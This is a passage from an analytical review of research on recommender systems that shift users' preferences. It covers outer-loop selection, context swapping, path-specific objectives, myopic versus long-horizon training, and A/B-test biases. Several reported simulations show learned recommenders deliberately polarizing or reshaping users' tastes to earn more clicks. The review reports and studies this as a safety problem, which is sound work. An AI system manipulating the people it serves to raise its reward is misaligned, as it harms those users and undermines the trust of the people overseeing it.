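The first rule produces covariate shift, because users who get articles they like visit more often. With an *α*₁ of 0.03, a user type gains 0.024 in loyalty from an article if its interest in the topic is 0.8, but only 0.006 if its interest is 0.2. The second rule, with an *α*₂ of 0.003, produces concept shift. If a type is interested in only two topics, at 0.6 and 0.8, showing it the first topic once changes those interests to about 0.602 and 0.799. Interest in the recommended topic always rises, even if the user disliked it or clicked on something else, and the rescaling reduces interest in everything else.

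The recommender is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It learns to predict which type of article a visitor will choose, then picks its recommendation at random according to the predicted probabilities. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 such networks in parallel, each with its own audience. The audiences started out identical and then developed separately. In population-based training, the most accurate networks replaced the least accurate every ten steps, and the settings stayed the same. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, using the same random seeds.

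The outer loop made the recommenders more accurate and sped up their training. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. In most runs, a single user type eventually made up almost the entire audience.

A more accurate recommender shows people their favourite topics more often, and in this model that changes their interests faster. More drift alone therefore doesn't prove that the outer loop selected recommenders for changing users, so the researchers compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop caused less drift than the others below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

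This comparison doesn't account for time. Two recommenders can reach the same accuracy after very different numbers of steps, and drift accumulates with every step, so some of the gap may come from how long each had been running. The 60% figure is also hard to reconcile with the printed rules. Under those rules, no type of user can have more than about a 24% chance of clicking on its favourite of the ten topics, so no recommender could predict 60% of clicks. Presumably the simulation used a rule that concentrated clicks more on users' favourite topics, or the researchers measured accuracy in some other way.

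Krueger and colleagues stress that their environment is built to produce shift. The experiment can show that an outer loop increases the shift, but not that recommendations change real people. The pattern also held only when the audience started out fairly evenly divided and the loyalty rate *α*₁ was higher than the interest rate *α*₂ (ten times as high in the main runs). They suggest that if interests change too quickly, the recommender has to keep relearning its predictions, which gives the outer loop less opportunity to select for useful shifts. Because the two rates act through different mechanisms, they aren't directly comparable, and it is hard to say which real platforms would meet this condition.

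### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no learner returns to the same copy before the next comparison.

With context swapping, a learner that cooperates in the repeated game still gives up 0.5 points, but the point that this adds to the next round goes to whichever learner plays that round. Population-based training compares learners with one another, so cooperating puts a learner at a disadvantage. Context swapping reduced cooperation to near the level of learners without an outer loop, and it had a similar effect in the prediction test. No Q-learner cooperated most of the time when the researchers used it.

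The exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. This may be because copying soon fills such a small population with closely related learners. A cooperative learner may then often follow a copy of itself and benefit from that copy's cooperation.

Context swapping failed in the news environment. With population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users shifted, and without population-based training, it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues had expected it to be unsuitable there because the copies of the audience diverge. Once the same type of user prefers politics in one copy and sport in another, a network that moves between copies can't learn what that type wants.

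Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, add that each learner eventually returns to the same audience. With 20 copies, this happens every 20 steps, so context swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. This matters little in the repeated game, where the effect of a move disappears after one round. But in the news environment, changes in users' interests last, so a learner that helped cause them can benefit when it returns.

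Farquhar and colleagues re-ran the news simulation with 100 random seeds and some changes. Each recommender made ten recommendations per step, and a user's interest in the recommended article directly set the chance of a click. In their runs, context swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift in users' preferences. Later, moving between audiences helped the networks avoid overfitting to any one audience. This made them more accurate, so they ended up causing more drift than networks that were not swapped.

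### Leaving changed preferences out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which leaves the learners where they are and changes how the outer loop scores them. It relies on a diagram of causes and effects. Under their definition, a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if its decisions affect that variable, which in turn affects its reward. In the news environment, recommendations affect the user's interests, which then affect later clicks. Their method calculates the reward as if this chain of effects were cut.

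They call the variables that a system shouldn't use in this way *delicate*. A variable is delicate if it is open to deliberate manipulation and it is hard to specify a good reward for it. They treat users' preferences as delicate because it is unclear who should decide which preferences a news site ought to encourage. They don't treat loyalty as delicate, since they consider it acceptable for a site to win loyal users through good service.

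To apply this to the news simulation, they scored each recommender on how well it would have done if its users' preferences had developed without its influence. They tried three versions of those hypothetical preferences:

- The preferences that users had at the start.
- The preferences that they would have developed under purely random recommendations.
- Preferences in which each user's favourite topic became slightly stronger at every step.

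All three versions led to less preference drift than ordinary population-based training. The amount of drift was similar across the three, though the version based on random recommendations did slightly better. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

This comparison is better evidence of selection than the original one between training with and without an outer loop. Both groups had the same kind of outer loop and reached similar accuracy, and the researchers changed only whether a recommender could raise its score by influencing users' preferences. The extra drift under ordinary scoring is therefore hard to explain as a by-product of better recommendations.

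Considerable drift remained even after Farquhar and colleagues removed the incentive. Purely random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more, as in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. Farquhar and colleagues call an environment *stable* if such side effects are unlikely to do harm. Their method makes a system safe only in a stable environment, and the news simulation isn't stable. They suggest a real environment might also be unstable, for example if the content that most interests someone also radicalizes them.

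Their method also lets a system make use of changes it didn't aim for. They illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short path. Under the new scoring, the agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. But if it moves at random one time in ten and accidentally pushes the person in, it then takes the short path.

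This means a recommender can still follow readers whose tastes change for reasons unrelated to it. It will also follow changes that it causes by accident, so the retraining loop can continue even when nothing in training favors causing them.

This scoring would be much harder to use on a real platform. In the simulation, the researchers know every user's interests and can recalculate the clicks as if those interests were different. A platform observes only the clicks of users it has already influenced, whether it is training recommenders or choosing between them in an A/B test. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't identify the required effects over more than one time step. A platform would need to make further assumptions about how preferences develop and to measure those preferences at least partly.

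Someone also has to decide which variables are delicate. In the re-run, the scoring barely affected the shift in who visited the site, which is what Farquhar and colleagues intended. A publisher that wanted to keep its less predictable readers would have to treat loyalty as delicate too.

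## Short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders compared

Myopic training is appealing as a safety measure because it gives a recommender no credit for later clicks, so it can't reward the recommender for giving up clicks today to make a user easier to please next month. Users can still change, however, and myopic training also doesn't reward the recommender for keeping them satisfied over time.

An example in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) shows how much worse a myopic system can do than a long-horizon one. Users leave at the first recommendation they dislike, and there are two categories of content, here called drama and comedy. All users like drama about 80% of the time. Half of them like comedy 95% of the time, and the other half only 10%. A myopic system always shows drama, because 80% is better than comedy's average of 52.5%, and users like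 an average of 4.01 recommendations before leaving. The long-horizon system always shows comedy, which raises this average to 9.55. Almost all of that comes from the comedy fans, who like an average of 19 recommendations each. Nine in ten of the other users leave at once, so the users who remain are mostly comedy fans.

### When changing users costs clicks

Short-sightedness helps most when a recommender would have to give up immediate clicks to change its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated such a case in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define user tampering as changing users' opinions through recommendations as part of a policy to maximize long-term engagement.

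In the simulation, a system recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five types of user. A strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. When left-wing or right-wing users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

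Showing a right-wing article to the strongly left-wing user loses 0.3 expected clicks, and a myopic system would count only this loss. But if 20 recommendations remain and the article raises the user's click rate on left-wing articles by *d*, it later leads to up to 20*d* extra clicks, which exceeds the 0.3-click loss if *d* is above 1.5 percentage points.

The researchers trained a Q-learner to maximize clicks over the whole sequence. With left-wing users, it began with centrist and left-wing articles, which allowed it to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, despite their low click rate, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use a polarizing strategy with centrists, whom recommendations could not influence in the simulation. The pattern also appeared with four types of user that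 were not in the training data.

However, a crude policy earned a similar number of clicks by recommending at random for the first third of the sequence and then sticking with the source that had the best record up to that point. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced tampering when a mostly harmless policy earned about as many clicks. But the result also means that tampering gained little, even in a simulation that rewarded it. They deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy, so even a small advantage would be enough for the system to learn tampering. The neural-network methods that large platforms use have no such guarantee and might not learn it.

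Their formal test for tampering is also too broad. Under their definition, a system exploits tampering if it ever recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations couldn't change preferences. A myopic system could meet this definition just by learning that left-wing users who have seen many right-wing articles now click more on left-wing ones. It would be responding to a change in its users without having been rewarded for causing it.

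### When good recommendations change users

In other models, showing people what they already like changes them, so a recommender can change its users without giving up any clicks. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell compared short-sighted and long-horizon training in a simulation where any recommendation can shift preferences.

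Users' preferences and items are both directions on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for an opposite. The user chooses an item from the feed with probability proportional to

(the item's share of the feed) × *e*^(*β* cos *angle*),

where *β* measures how consistently the user follows their preferences. The researchers made *β* depend on the preferences themselves, with a small peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a larger peak of 4 at 270 degrees. If the feed contains an even mix of everything, average engagement is about 0.45 for a user at 80 degrees and 0.86 for one at 270. A recommender therefore gains from moving users to 270 degrees. They start at around 130.

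Preferences change according to a rule adapted from economics. Users expect future feeds to look like the most common items in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that such feeds would satisfy.

Both recommenders used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a discount factor of 0 for the myopic one and 0.99 for the long-horizon one. The table shows total engagement with the items users chose. The first column is based on the preferences users had at the time. The second shows engagement with the same items recalculated using users' initial preferences, and the third uses the preferences they would have developed under a random recommender.

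| Training | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31% over myopic training, but users ended up choosing items that, on balance, would have had no appeal to them at the start. It also concentrated their preferences in one small region of the circle. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The gap between the first two columns is 3.72 for the myopic recommender and 7.57 for the long-horizon one, so by this measure the myopic recommender caused about half as much shift.

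That proportion depends on the simulation's design. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they note that not all real settings are like this. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a short-sighted system would have little incentive to show people the articles that polarize them, so using one might prevent almost all of the shift.

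### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms forecast how a new recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it. They define *safe shifts* as changes in preferences that the designers trust not to be especially harmful, and they penalize a recommender for departing from them. They try one version in which preferences stay as they were at the start, and another that uses "natural preference shifts", the changes that would occur under a random recommender.

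The penalty is users' engagement with their chosen items minus the engagement they would have had with those items under the safe preferences. With the experiment's weights, maximizing engagement minus the penalties is the same as maximizing the sum of the table's three columns. Adding the penalties to long-horizon training raised this sum from 6.33 to 16.05.

With the penalty, engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, although the paper describes the loss as slight. The new level is below that of ordinary myopic training. The penalized recommender's items also suited users' initial preferences better than their actual ones (6.21 against 5.28), so it was still serving tastes that users had partly moved on from. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system shouldn't actively keep preferences fixed, which is one reason they combine several measures.

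A real platform can't observe preferences, so the researchers also tested whether it could learn from its logs how preferences change. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of feeds and choices. Given a user's history, the network outputs a probability for each possible preference. A fixed formula, which the researchers assume is known, combines these probabilities with the next feed to predict the next choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the log. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use it to produce a feed, draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat.

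The forecasts correctly ranked the penalized long-horizon recommenders above the unpenalized ones, but they overestimated the scores of the unpenalized ones. The long-horizon recommender in the table had a combined score of 6.33, while its forecast was 8.91. Another, which had trained on the network's simulated users, scored 3.36, while its forecast was 7.17. This kind of error is dangerous because it is largest for the recommender that most needs to be caught. The network had also learned from largely random feeds, which gave it more varied data than a platform's log would normally contain.

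### Is random exposure neutral?

Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender to approximate how people would change without the system's influence. Their ideal baseline would be a person who could see and process all available content and had full control over their own development. They use random feeds instead because these at least remove the recommender's choices.

But random feeds influence people too. In this simulation, they moved users towards the peak at 80 degrees, and in the simulations by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, they also caused drift. The result also depends on the catalogue. If most uploads are celebrity gossip, users of a random feed will see mostly gossip, and creators may have uploaded so much of it because earlier recommenders promoted it. Without a recommender, people would search, follow their friends or buy a newspaper rather than read at random. A random feed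 is useful as a fixed point of comparison, but how closely a recommender's results match it doesn't establish whether the recommender is safe.

The choice of baseline determines which version of a person's preferences is used to judge the outcome. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats this problem more generally, using models in which a person's reward function can change, so the same event can be good by one set of preferences and bad by another. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

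### Scoring as if preferences were out of reach

Farquhar and colleagues avoid having to say which shifts are good by removing the incentive to cause any. In their causal diagram, a recommendation can affect later clicks by two main routes:

- recommendation → loyalty → later clicks
- recommendation → preferences → later clicks

A path-specific objective ignores only the second route and calculates the reward using the preferences users would have had by default. The news simulation used this objective only to score recommenders in the outer loop, but the objective can also replace a long-horizon learner's reward.

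To see how this differs from the other designs, suppose a news app shows a reader one story today and, if the reader returns, another tomorrow. The reader normally clicks on 35% of sports stories and 30% of political ones.

| Story today | Click rate today | Chance of return | Best click rate tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 35% | 80% | 35%, for sport |
| Politics | 30% | 80% | 50%, for politics, because the reader's taste has changed |
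| Health guide | 32% | 100% | 35%, for sport |

Myopic training picks sport, which has the highest click rate today. Long-horizon training picks politics, which brings 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.70 expected clicks over the two days, compared with 0.67 for the health guide and 0.63 for sport. A path-specific objective calculates tomorrow's clicks as if the reader's taste had not changed. Politics then scores 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.58, and the health guide scores highest because it makes the reader more likely to return.

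A large enough penalty can lead to the same choice. Suppose the score also includes *w* times the clicks that the reader's original tastes would have produced. Those clicks come to 0.54 for politics and 0.67 for the health guide, so the guide wins if *w* is above about 0.23. Below that, the extra clicks from changing the reader's taste outweigh the penalty.

The following table compares the four designs.

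| Design | What training maximizes | Remaining incentive to change preferences | Remaining side effects | What designers must know about users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | The next response | None in the inner loop, but an outer loop can reveal one | Changes caused by showing people what they click on now | How likely they are to click on each item |
| Long-horizon | All later responses, discounted | Present if changed preferences bring more clicks | The same, as well as changes that training rewards | How they respond over many steps, but not why |
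| Long-horizon with penalty | Later responses minus a cost for unsafe shifts | Present if the gain exceeds the penalty | Feeds that lag behind users' tastes, and shifts that the penalty misses | Their preferences, how these change and which changes are safe |
| Path-specific | Later responses, as if recommendations didn't affect preferences | None, if the causal diagram is right | Changes caused by accurate recommendations | How their preferences would have developed by default |

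The two designs that deal with preferences explicitly require the most knowledge about users. The simplest path-specific default freezes a model of the user's preferences and scores the system against it. As Kasirzadeh and Evans point out about a similar proposal, such a system would keep neglecting politics even if a reader had become interested in it independently of the recommendations. Updating the model from the reader's clicks would solve this, but the updates would also include changes that the recommendations caused. To avoid both problems, a platform has to distinguish the two kinds of change, and its click log doesn't show which is which.

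### How short-sighted production systems are

Whether a recommender is short-sighted depends on which later events count towards its training objective or ranking score, not on the length of the user history it takes as input, which is long in many modern systems. LinkedIn's 2026 feed ranker, for example, is a sequence model, but it predicts how a member will react to the post in front of them.

Recommender systems are still largely short-sighted. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that large systems commonly learn from immediate feedback and still rarely use reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pinterest's Related Pins page used a weighted sum of the predicted chances of clicks, saves and other immediate actions. Pinterest added the chance that a user would save an item and then revisit it in their own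 profile. A revisit meant either seeing the item there again the same day or tapping on it within about a week. In a two-month test with 24 million users, this change increased the number of active users by 0.1%.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Pinterest system that credits a recommendation for actions that follow it in the same session, such as saves and downloads, with less credit for later actions. Pinterest uses the method in its home feed, related items, search and notifications.

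These systems still learn by predicting labels in a log, but they are no longer strictly short-sighted. An item can now rank higher because users do more after seeing it, and one possible reason is that it changed what they wanted. The incentive to change what users want is limited, because items get credit only for activity up to the end of a session or within about a week, and the systems don't learn to plan sequences of recommendations as Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner did. The log also isn't enough to tell whether an item caused the later activity or appealed to users who were already more active.

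A few companies use long-horizon reinforcement learning on live users. Ben Ayed and colleagues tested a system that maximizes engagement over a session against one that ranks by immediate response. The session-based system raised the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. It had trained on simulated users, whose reactions the existing one-step model predicted from their most recent interactions. If that model predicts more engagement after a certain run of videos, the system can learn to exploit that pattern whether or not the videos change anyone's taste. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that optimizes the long-run value of relationships between users and creators. On the Chinese video app Kuaishou, this system raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%.

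Such gains don't show that a system benefits from changing its users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about an earlier reinforcement-learning system in a live video recommender. One correction for biased data nearly tripled how often the system put forward videos from outside the historically top ranks, and another raised watch time by 0.85%. But the experiments didn't isolate how recommendations affected users' later behaviour, so the gains may have come entirely from better choices of what to show.

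## A/B tests and launch decisions as a second layer of optimization

Before launching a new ranker, a platform usually tests it on some of its users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. This comparison can favour a ranker that changes its users, even if the ranker was trained only to optimize immediate clicks.

### From assignment to launch

Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of an app that ranks videos by a weighted sum of the predicted chance that the user finishes the video and the predicted time they will spend on it. Users tend to finish short videos but spend more time on long ones, so the weight on finishing affects which kind they see.

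Suppose engineers want to know whether a lower weight would be better. In an A/B test, the app randomly assigns users to a treatment group, which gets the new weight, or a control group, which keeps the old one. Users normally stay in the same group throughout. The engineers then compare the two groups on a launch metric, such as daily watch time. They also check guardrail metrics, such as complaints, which a launch must not worsen by more than a set amount. If the new weight improves the launch metric and keeps the guardrail metrics within their limits, the engineers extend it to more users in stages, known as a ramp-up, and it becomes the control in later tests.

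Repeated tests form an outer loop like the ones that Krueger and colleagues simulated. The variants are the population, the launch metric is their fitness, and the launched model is the parent of the next variants. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe the development of YouTube's ranker as two nested optimizations:

*θ*\*(Φ) = argmin_*θ* *L*(*D*; *θ*, Φ), and

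Φ\* = argmax_Φ *M*(*θ*\*(Φ)).

The first layer is ordinary training, which finds the parameters *θ* with the lowest loss *L* on the log *D*. The second layer looks for the configuration Φ whose trained model achieves the best online metrics *M*, within limits such as training cost. Φ includes the model's architecture and the definition of its reward.

The analogy with population-based training is loose, however. People usually propose the variants rather than generating them at random, and they can drop an idea that looks manipulative. Guardrail metrics can block a winning variant, but only for harms they measure. A launch decision also usually selects a design or a few weights, not all the parameters of a trained network.

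Learned parameters carry over after a launch only if engineers warm-start the model, which means continuing to train from existing parameters. In Si's procedure, the models for both groups start from the current production model. If the app then launches the treatment model as it stands, it keeps whatever that model learned from its test users. If engineers retrain from scratch, only the design carries over, but it can still affect recommendations. For example, a lower weight on finishing would keep favouring long videos however often engineers retrained the predictions.

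Some platforms are automating the outer loop, which makes the analogy closer. In the YouTube system, agents built on a large language model read a journal of past experiments, propose new configurations and decide which ones to test on live users. One type of agent searches the logs for patterns, such as a link between sharing and watch time, and then rewrites the label that the ranker learns from. The agents can see which configurations raised the online metrics and build on them. YouTube's ranker is already trained for long-term value, but the same outer loop could select among myopic rankers. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several similar systems. In one of them, *AgentX* (2026), a change must pass guardrails and human review before it is tested live.

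### How selection picks up changes in users

Suppose a variant's measured gain on the launch metric is

*G* = *P* + *U* + *N*,

where *P* comes from better prediction, *U* from changes in users during the test, and *N* from noise. Assume that the three parts are independent and normally distributed, and that each averages zero over all the variants tested. The expected contribution of changed users to a measured gain of *g* is then

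E[*U* | *G* = *g*] = *g* × Cov(*U*, *G*)/Var(*G*) = *g* × *σ*_U²/(*σ*_P² + *σ*_U² + *σ*_N²).

The first step is a standard result for normal variables. The second uses independence, which makes the covariance of *U* with the total equal to the variance of *U*.

With invented standard deviations of 0.3% for prediction, 0.1% for user change and 0.3% for noise, user change accounts for 0.01/0.19, or about 5%, of the measured gain. For a launch with a measured gain of 0.5%, that is about 0.026 percentage points. Over 200 such launches, the measured gains add up to 100 points, of which about 5 come from changed users, 47 from better prediction and 47 from noise.

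This selection can happen without anyone intending it. The average of *U* is zero across all the variants tested but positive among those launched, because the launch rule selects variants with high totals. If every variant shifted users by the same amount, the launched ones would too, but as a side effect rather than through selection. Selection would also be very hard to notice in any single test. Among launches with a measured gain of 0.5%, *U* still has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so about 39% of them would have a negative *U*.

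The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

- **Size.** The share depends on the square of *σ*_U. Doubling it to 0.2% raises the total from about 5 points to 18, and halving it to 0.05% lowers the total to 1.4.
- **Independence.** In several of the simulations in earlier sections, more accurate recommenders changed users more. If *P* and *U* had a correlation of 0.5, the total would be about 11 points, though some of this would be a by-product of selecting for better prediction.
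- **Centring on zero.** If the variants tested wore users out by an average of just 0.03 points, the launched ones would have almost no net gain from changed users.
- **Adding up.** The total assumes that every gain lasts and that later launches neither repeat nor undo earlier ones.

The real value of *σ*_U is hard to measure because an ordinary test shows only the total gain. Noise is easier to correct. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates for launched experiments are often too high, and describes how shrinking them reduces this bias at Meta. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines the "winner's curse" for a launched variant as the gap between its estimated and true effects. In the example, this gap averages about 0.24 points per launch. The error also accumulates across launches, and *MUSE* (2025) cites earlier work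 on how adding up only the significant experiments overstates their total impact. Shrinkage can remove the expected noise from such a total, but not the effect of user change, which really does raise the metric.

### What a test can reward

A change in users can help a variant win a test only if it raises the metric before the test ends. Suppose the 0.1% in the example is the standard deviation of a variant's eventual effect on users, and only a fifth of that effect appears before the test ends. Changes in users would then contribute about 1 point over the 200 launches instead of 5. A change that wears off soon after the launch may have helped the variant win, but it adds nothing to the long-run total.

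Some changes have little visible effect until most of the platform has switched to them. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a thumbnail redesign that launched in two phases. Tests found no significant effect before either launch, but key metrics rose after both. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, suggest that creators adapted their thumbnails to the new format and that the feedback loop then amplified content that suited it. Changes to ranking objectives also showed larger gains after launch than before.

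They give no figures, and a comparison before and after a launch can include the effects of unrelated changes. But if their explanation is right, these later gains were a side effect of the launch, because the tests couldn't have selected the redesign for them.

The last condition is that the test attributes the change to the variant that caused it. An ordinary A/B test does this well because each user stays in one group. If a ranker makes its users more interested in politics, their extra clicks count toward that ranker's score. Attribution becomes less clear when both rankers are trained on the same log.

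### Two rankers, one log

Companies commonly train both rankers in an A/B test on the pooled data, so each learns from responses to the other's recommendations. This distorts the estimate of what would happen if the platform switched every user from one algorithm to the other. Brennan, Cong and colleagues (2025) call this error symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

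Si measured this bias in a simulation of the video app. The test split 1.28 million users evenly between finishing weights of 10 and 9, and the models updated after every 128 users. Si ran the test 100 times with each of four training methods, then repeated it with identical weights in both groups to count false alarms. The table gives the results for watch time, in the simulation's own units.

| Training during the test | Average error in the estimated effect | Standard deviation across tests | False alarms |
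|---|---|---|---|
| Both models use the pooled log | 0.059 | 0.009 | 7% |
| No retraining | 0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| Each model uses only its own group's log | 0.008 | 0.042 | 65% |
| Both use the pooled log, with weights | 0.005 | 0.012 | 9% |

Separate logs removed most of the bias but caused many false positives. Two copies of the same design learned different parameters by chance, and the standard significance test counted the resulting difference as an effect of the design. The average error with separate logs rose to 0.021 when only 20% of users were in the treatment group.

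The weighted method uses an extra model to estimate how likely each logged recommendation was to come from the treatment group. When it trains the treatment ranker, it multiplies the loss on each observation by

Pr(treatment | *x*)/*p*,

where *x* describes the user and the item, and *p* is the treatment group's share of users. The control ranker gets the corresponding weights. A recommendation that was equally likely under both rankers has a weight of 1 for both, so neither loses the data.

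Brennan and colleagues compared ways of running the test. In their theoretical model, if the data from each algorithm help both algorithms equally, splitting the log between two equal groups only halves the bias. Some bias remains because each ranker learns from half as much data as it would after a full launch. In their simulations of 100 users and 1,000 items, a test with pooled data exaggerated how often users took up recommendations by nearly a factor of ten in the worst cases. Assigning similar users to the same group, splitting the log, and splitting both the log and the catalogue all reduced the bias. In the main comparison, splitting both worked best and grouping similar users worked least well.

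Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the bias in a live test. A large platform assigned each country to one of two rankers, and the treatment ranker promoted recently published content. Viewers in control countries also watched more new content if their viewing overlapped more with that of treated countries, presumably because the control ranker had learned from the treated users' responses. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation isn't rigorous evidence of how much assigning whole countries reduces the bias.

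Pooling can even make the worse algorithm win the test. Suppose again that readers click on 50% of stories about topic A and 60% about topic B. On its own, a greedy ranker can get stuck on A. If it shares a log with a ranker that picks at random a tenth of the time, the other ranker's data soon show that B is better. The greedy ranker then shows only B and gets a click rate of 60%, while the exploring ranker still shows A in 5% of views and gets 59.5%. The test favours the greedy ranker, but after launch it will no longer have data from a ranker that explores new topics.

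Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove a general version of this result. The greedy algorithm's expected loss, compared with always showing the best option, grows in proportion to time when it runs alone, but stays below a constant when it shares data with common exploring algorithms. If the worse algorithm explores too much, sharing data doesn't reverse the comparison. Li and colleagues suggest watching overall results during the ramp-up. If performance falls as more users get the apparent winner, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm. Launch decisions made without this check could favor algorithms that explore less, leaving the retraining loop with more uncorrected mistakes.

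*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a related problem that arises when only one ranker uses a certain user feature. That ranker's choices depend on information the other ranker lacks, so training the other ranker on the pooled log can bias its estimates of which recommendations work. Training each ranker only on its own log also solves this, but leaves each with less data.

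In advertising auctions, the ranker also affects which records exist, because a losing bid produces no data. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026, *BAFF*) looked for a compromise between pooled and separate logs by letting the treatment model train on a record from the control model only if the two models would have made similar enough choices. One filter compares the ads they would have chosen, and another drops records where the control model bid more than the treatment model would have.

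Each method was judged by how closely its model matched a reference model trained on data from serving all the traffic alone. In a simulation, the divergence from the reference model's choices was 6.61 thousandths with pooled data and 0.80 thousandths with separate logs. It fell to 0.51 thousandths with a strict filter on the choice of ad, which kept 22% of the control records. The bid filter made little difference.

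Oh and colleagues then ran a three-day live comparison for one advertiser. The reference model's cost per click was 19.58 in local currency, compared with 9.73 for pooled data, 10.74 for separate logs and 20.02 for the strict bid filter. In an ordinary test, the two low figures would have counted as improvements. The live results are only suggestive, though, because the 95% confidence intervals for the reference model (13.33–32.16) and pooled data (5.95–20.08) overlap.

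### Whether separate logs would strengthen selection

Pooling data in an A/B test resembles context swapping in that one variant's actions can benefit another. Context swapping moves each learner to a different audience, so a learner benefits from users that another learner changed. But with pooled data, each variant keeps its own users, and only the information about them is shared.

Suppose everyone clicks on 30% of sports stories, and a new ranker has raised its readers' click rate on political stories from 20% to 33%. Each ranker estimates a single click rate per topic. If both learn from a pooled log with equally many views of political stories from each group, they estimate 26.5% for politics, show sports instead, and tie at 30%. If each learns from a separate log, the new ranker learns its readers' true rate of 33%, shows politics, and wins by three percentage points because it changed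 its readers.

Pooling can also overstate a ranker's advantage. If the treatment group's click rate on politics had risen to 45%, the pooled estimate would be 32.5%, and both rankers would show politics. The treatment group would click on 45% of the stories and the control group on 20%, a lead of 25 points. With separate logs, the control ranker would have kept showing sport, and the lead would be 15 points. Both distortions should be smaller for rankers that rely mainly on each reader's own history.

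Brennan and colleagues argue that an A/B test should measure the feedback loops within each algorithm and suppress those between algorithms. That is the right aim for predicting the effect of a launch, but it credits each algorithm with the changes it causes in its users. Separate logs therefore strengthen selection for algorithms that change their users in cases where pooled logs had hidden the benefits of those changes.

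The extra noise from separate logs counteracts this effect. In Si's simulation, separate logs made the estimated effect on watch time nearly five times as variable as pooling did. If separation only doubled the standard deviation of the noise in the selection example, from 0.3% to 0.6%, the share from changed users would fall from about 5% to 2%. The standard deviation of user change would have to rise from 0.1% to about 0.16% to bring the share back to about 5%. Nobody has tested which effect is larger, since the simulated users in these studies have fixed tastes.

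A switchback test, which gives all users one algorithm for a while and then the other, is closer to context swapping. Li and colleagues note that a user may see a product under one algorithm and buy it under the next. Experimenters regard this carryover as a flaw, but it would also prevent a ranker from being credited with the full effect of a lasting change in its users.

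## Long-term metrics and what long experiments have found

Launch tests usually end within weeks, but platforms' business depends on retention, or how many people keep coming back over much longer periods. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes objectives at several levels. The ranking formula uses predictions about single items, while launch decisions use differences in clicks or views over one or two weeks. Companies judge teams over 6 to 12 months against a holdout, a group of users from whom they withhold the new features. The top level consists of company-wide totals such as daily active users and revenue. A company can therefore train its ranker only on immediate clicks and still optimize for whether users return at these slower levels.

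### Why most tests are short

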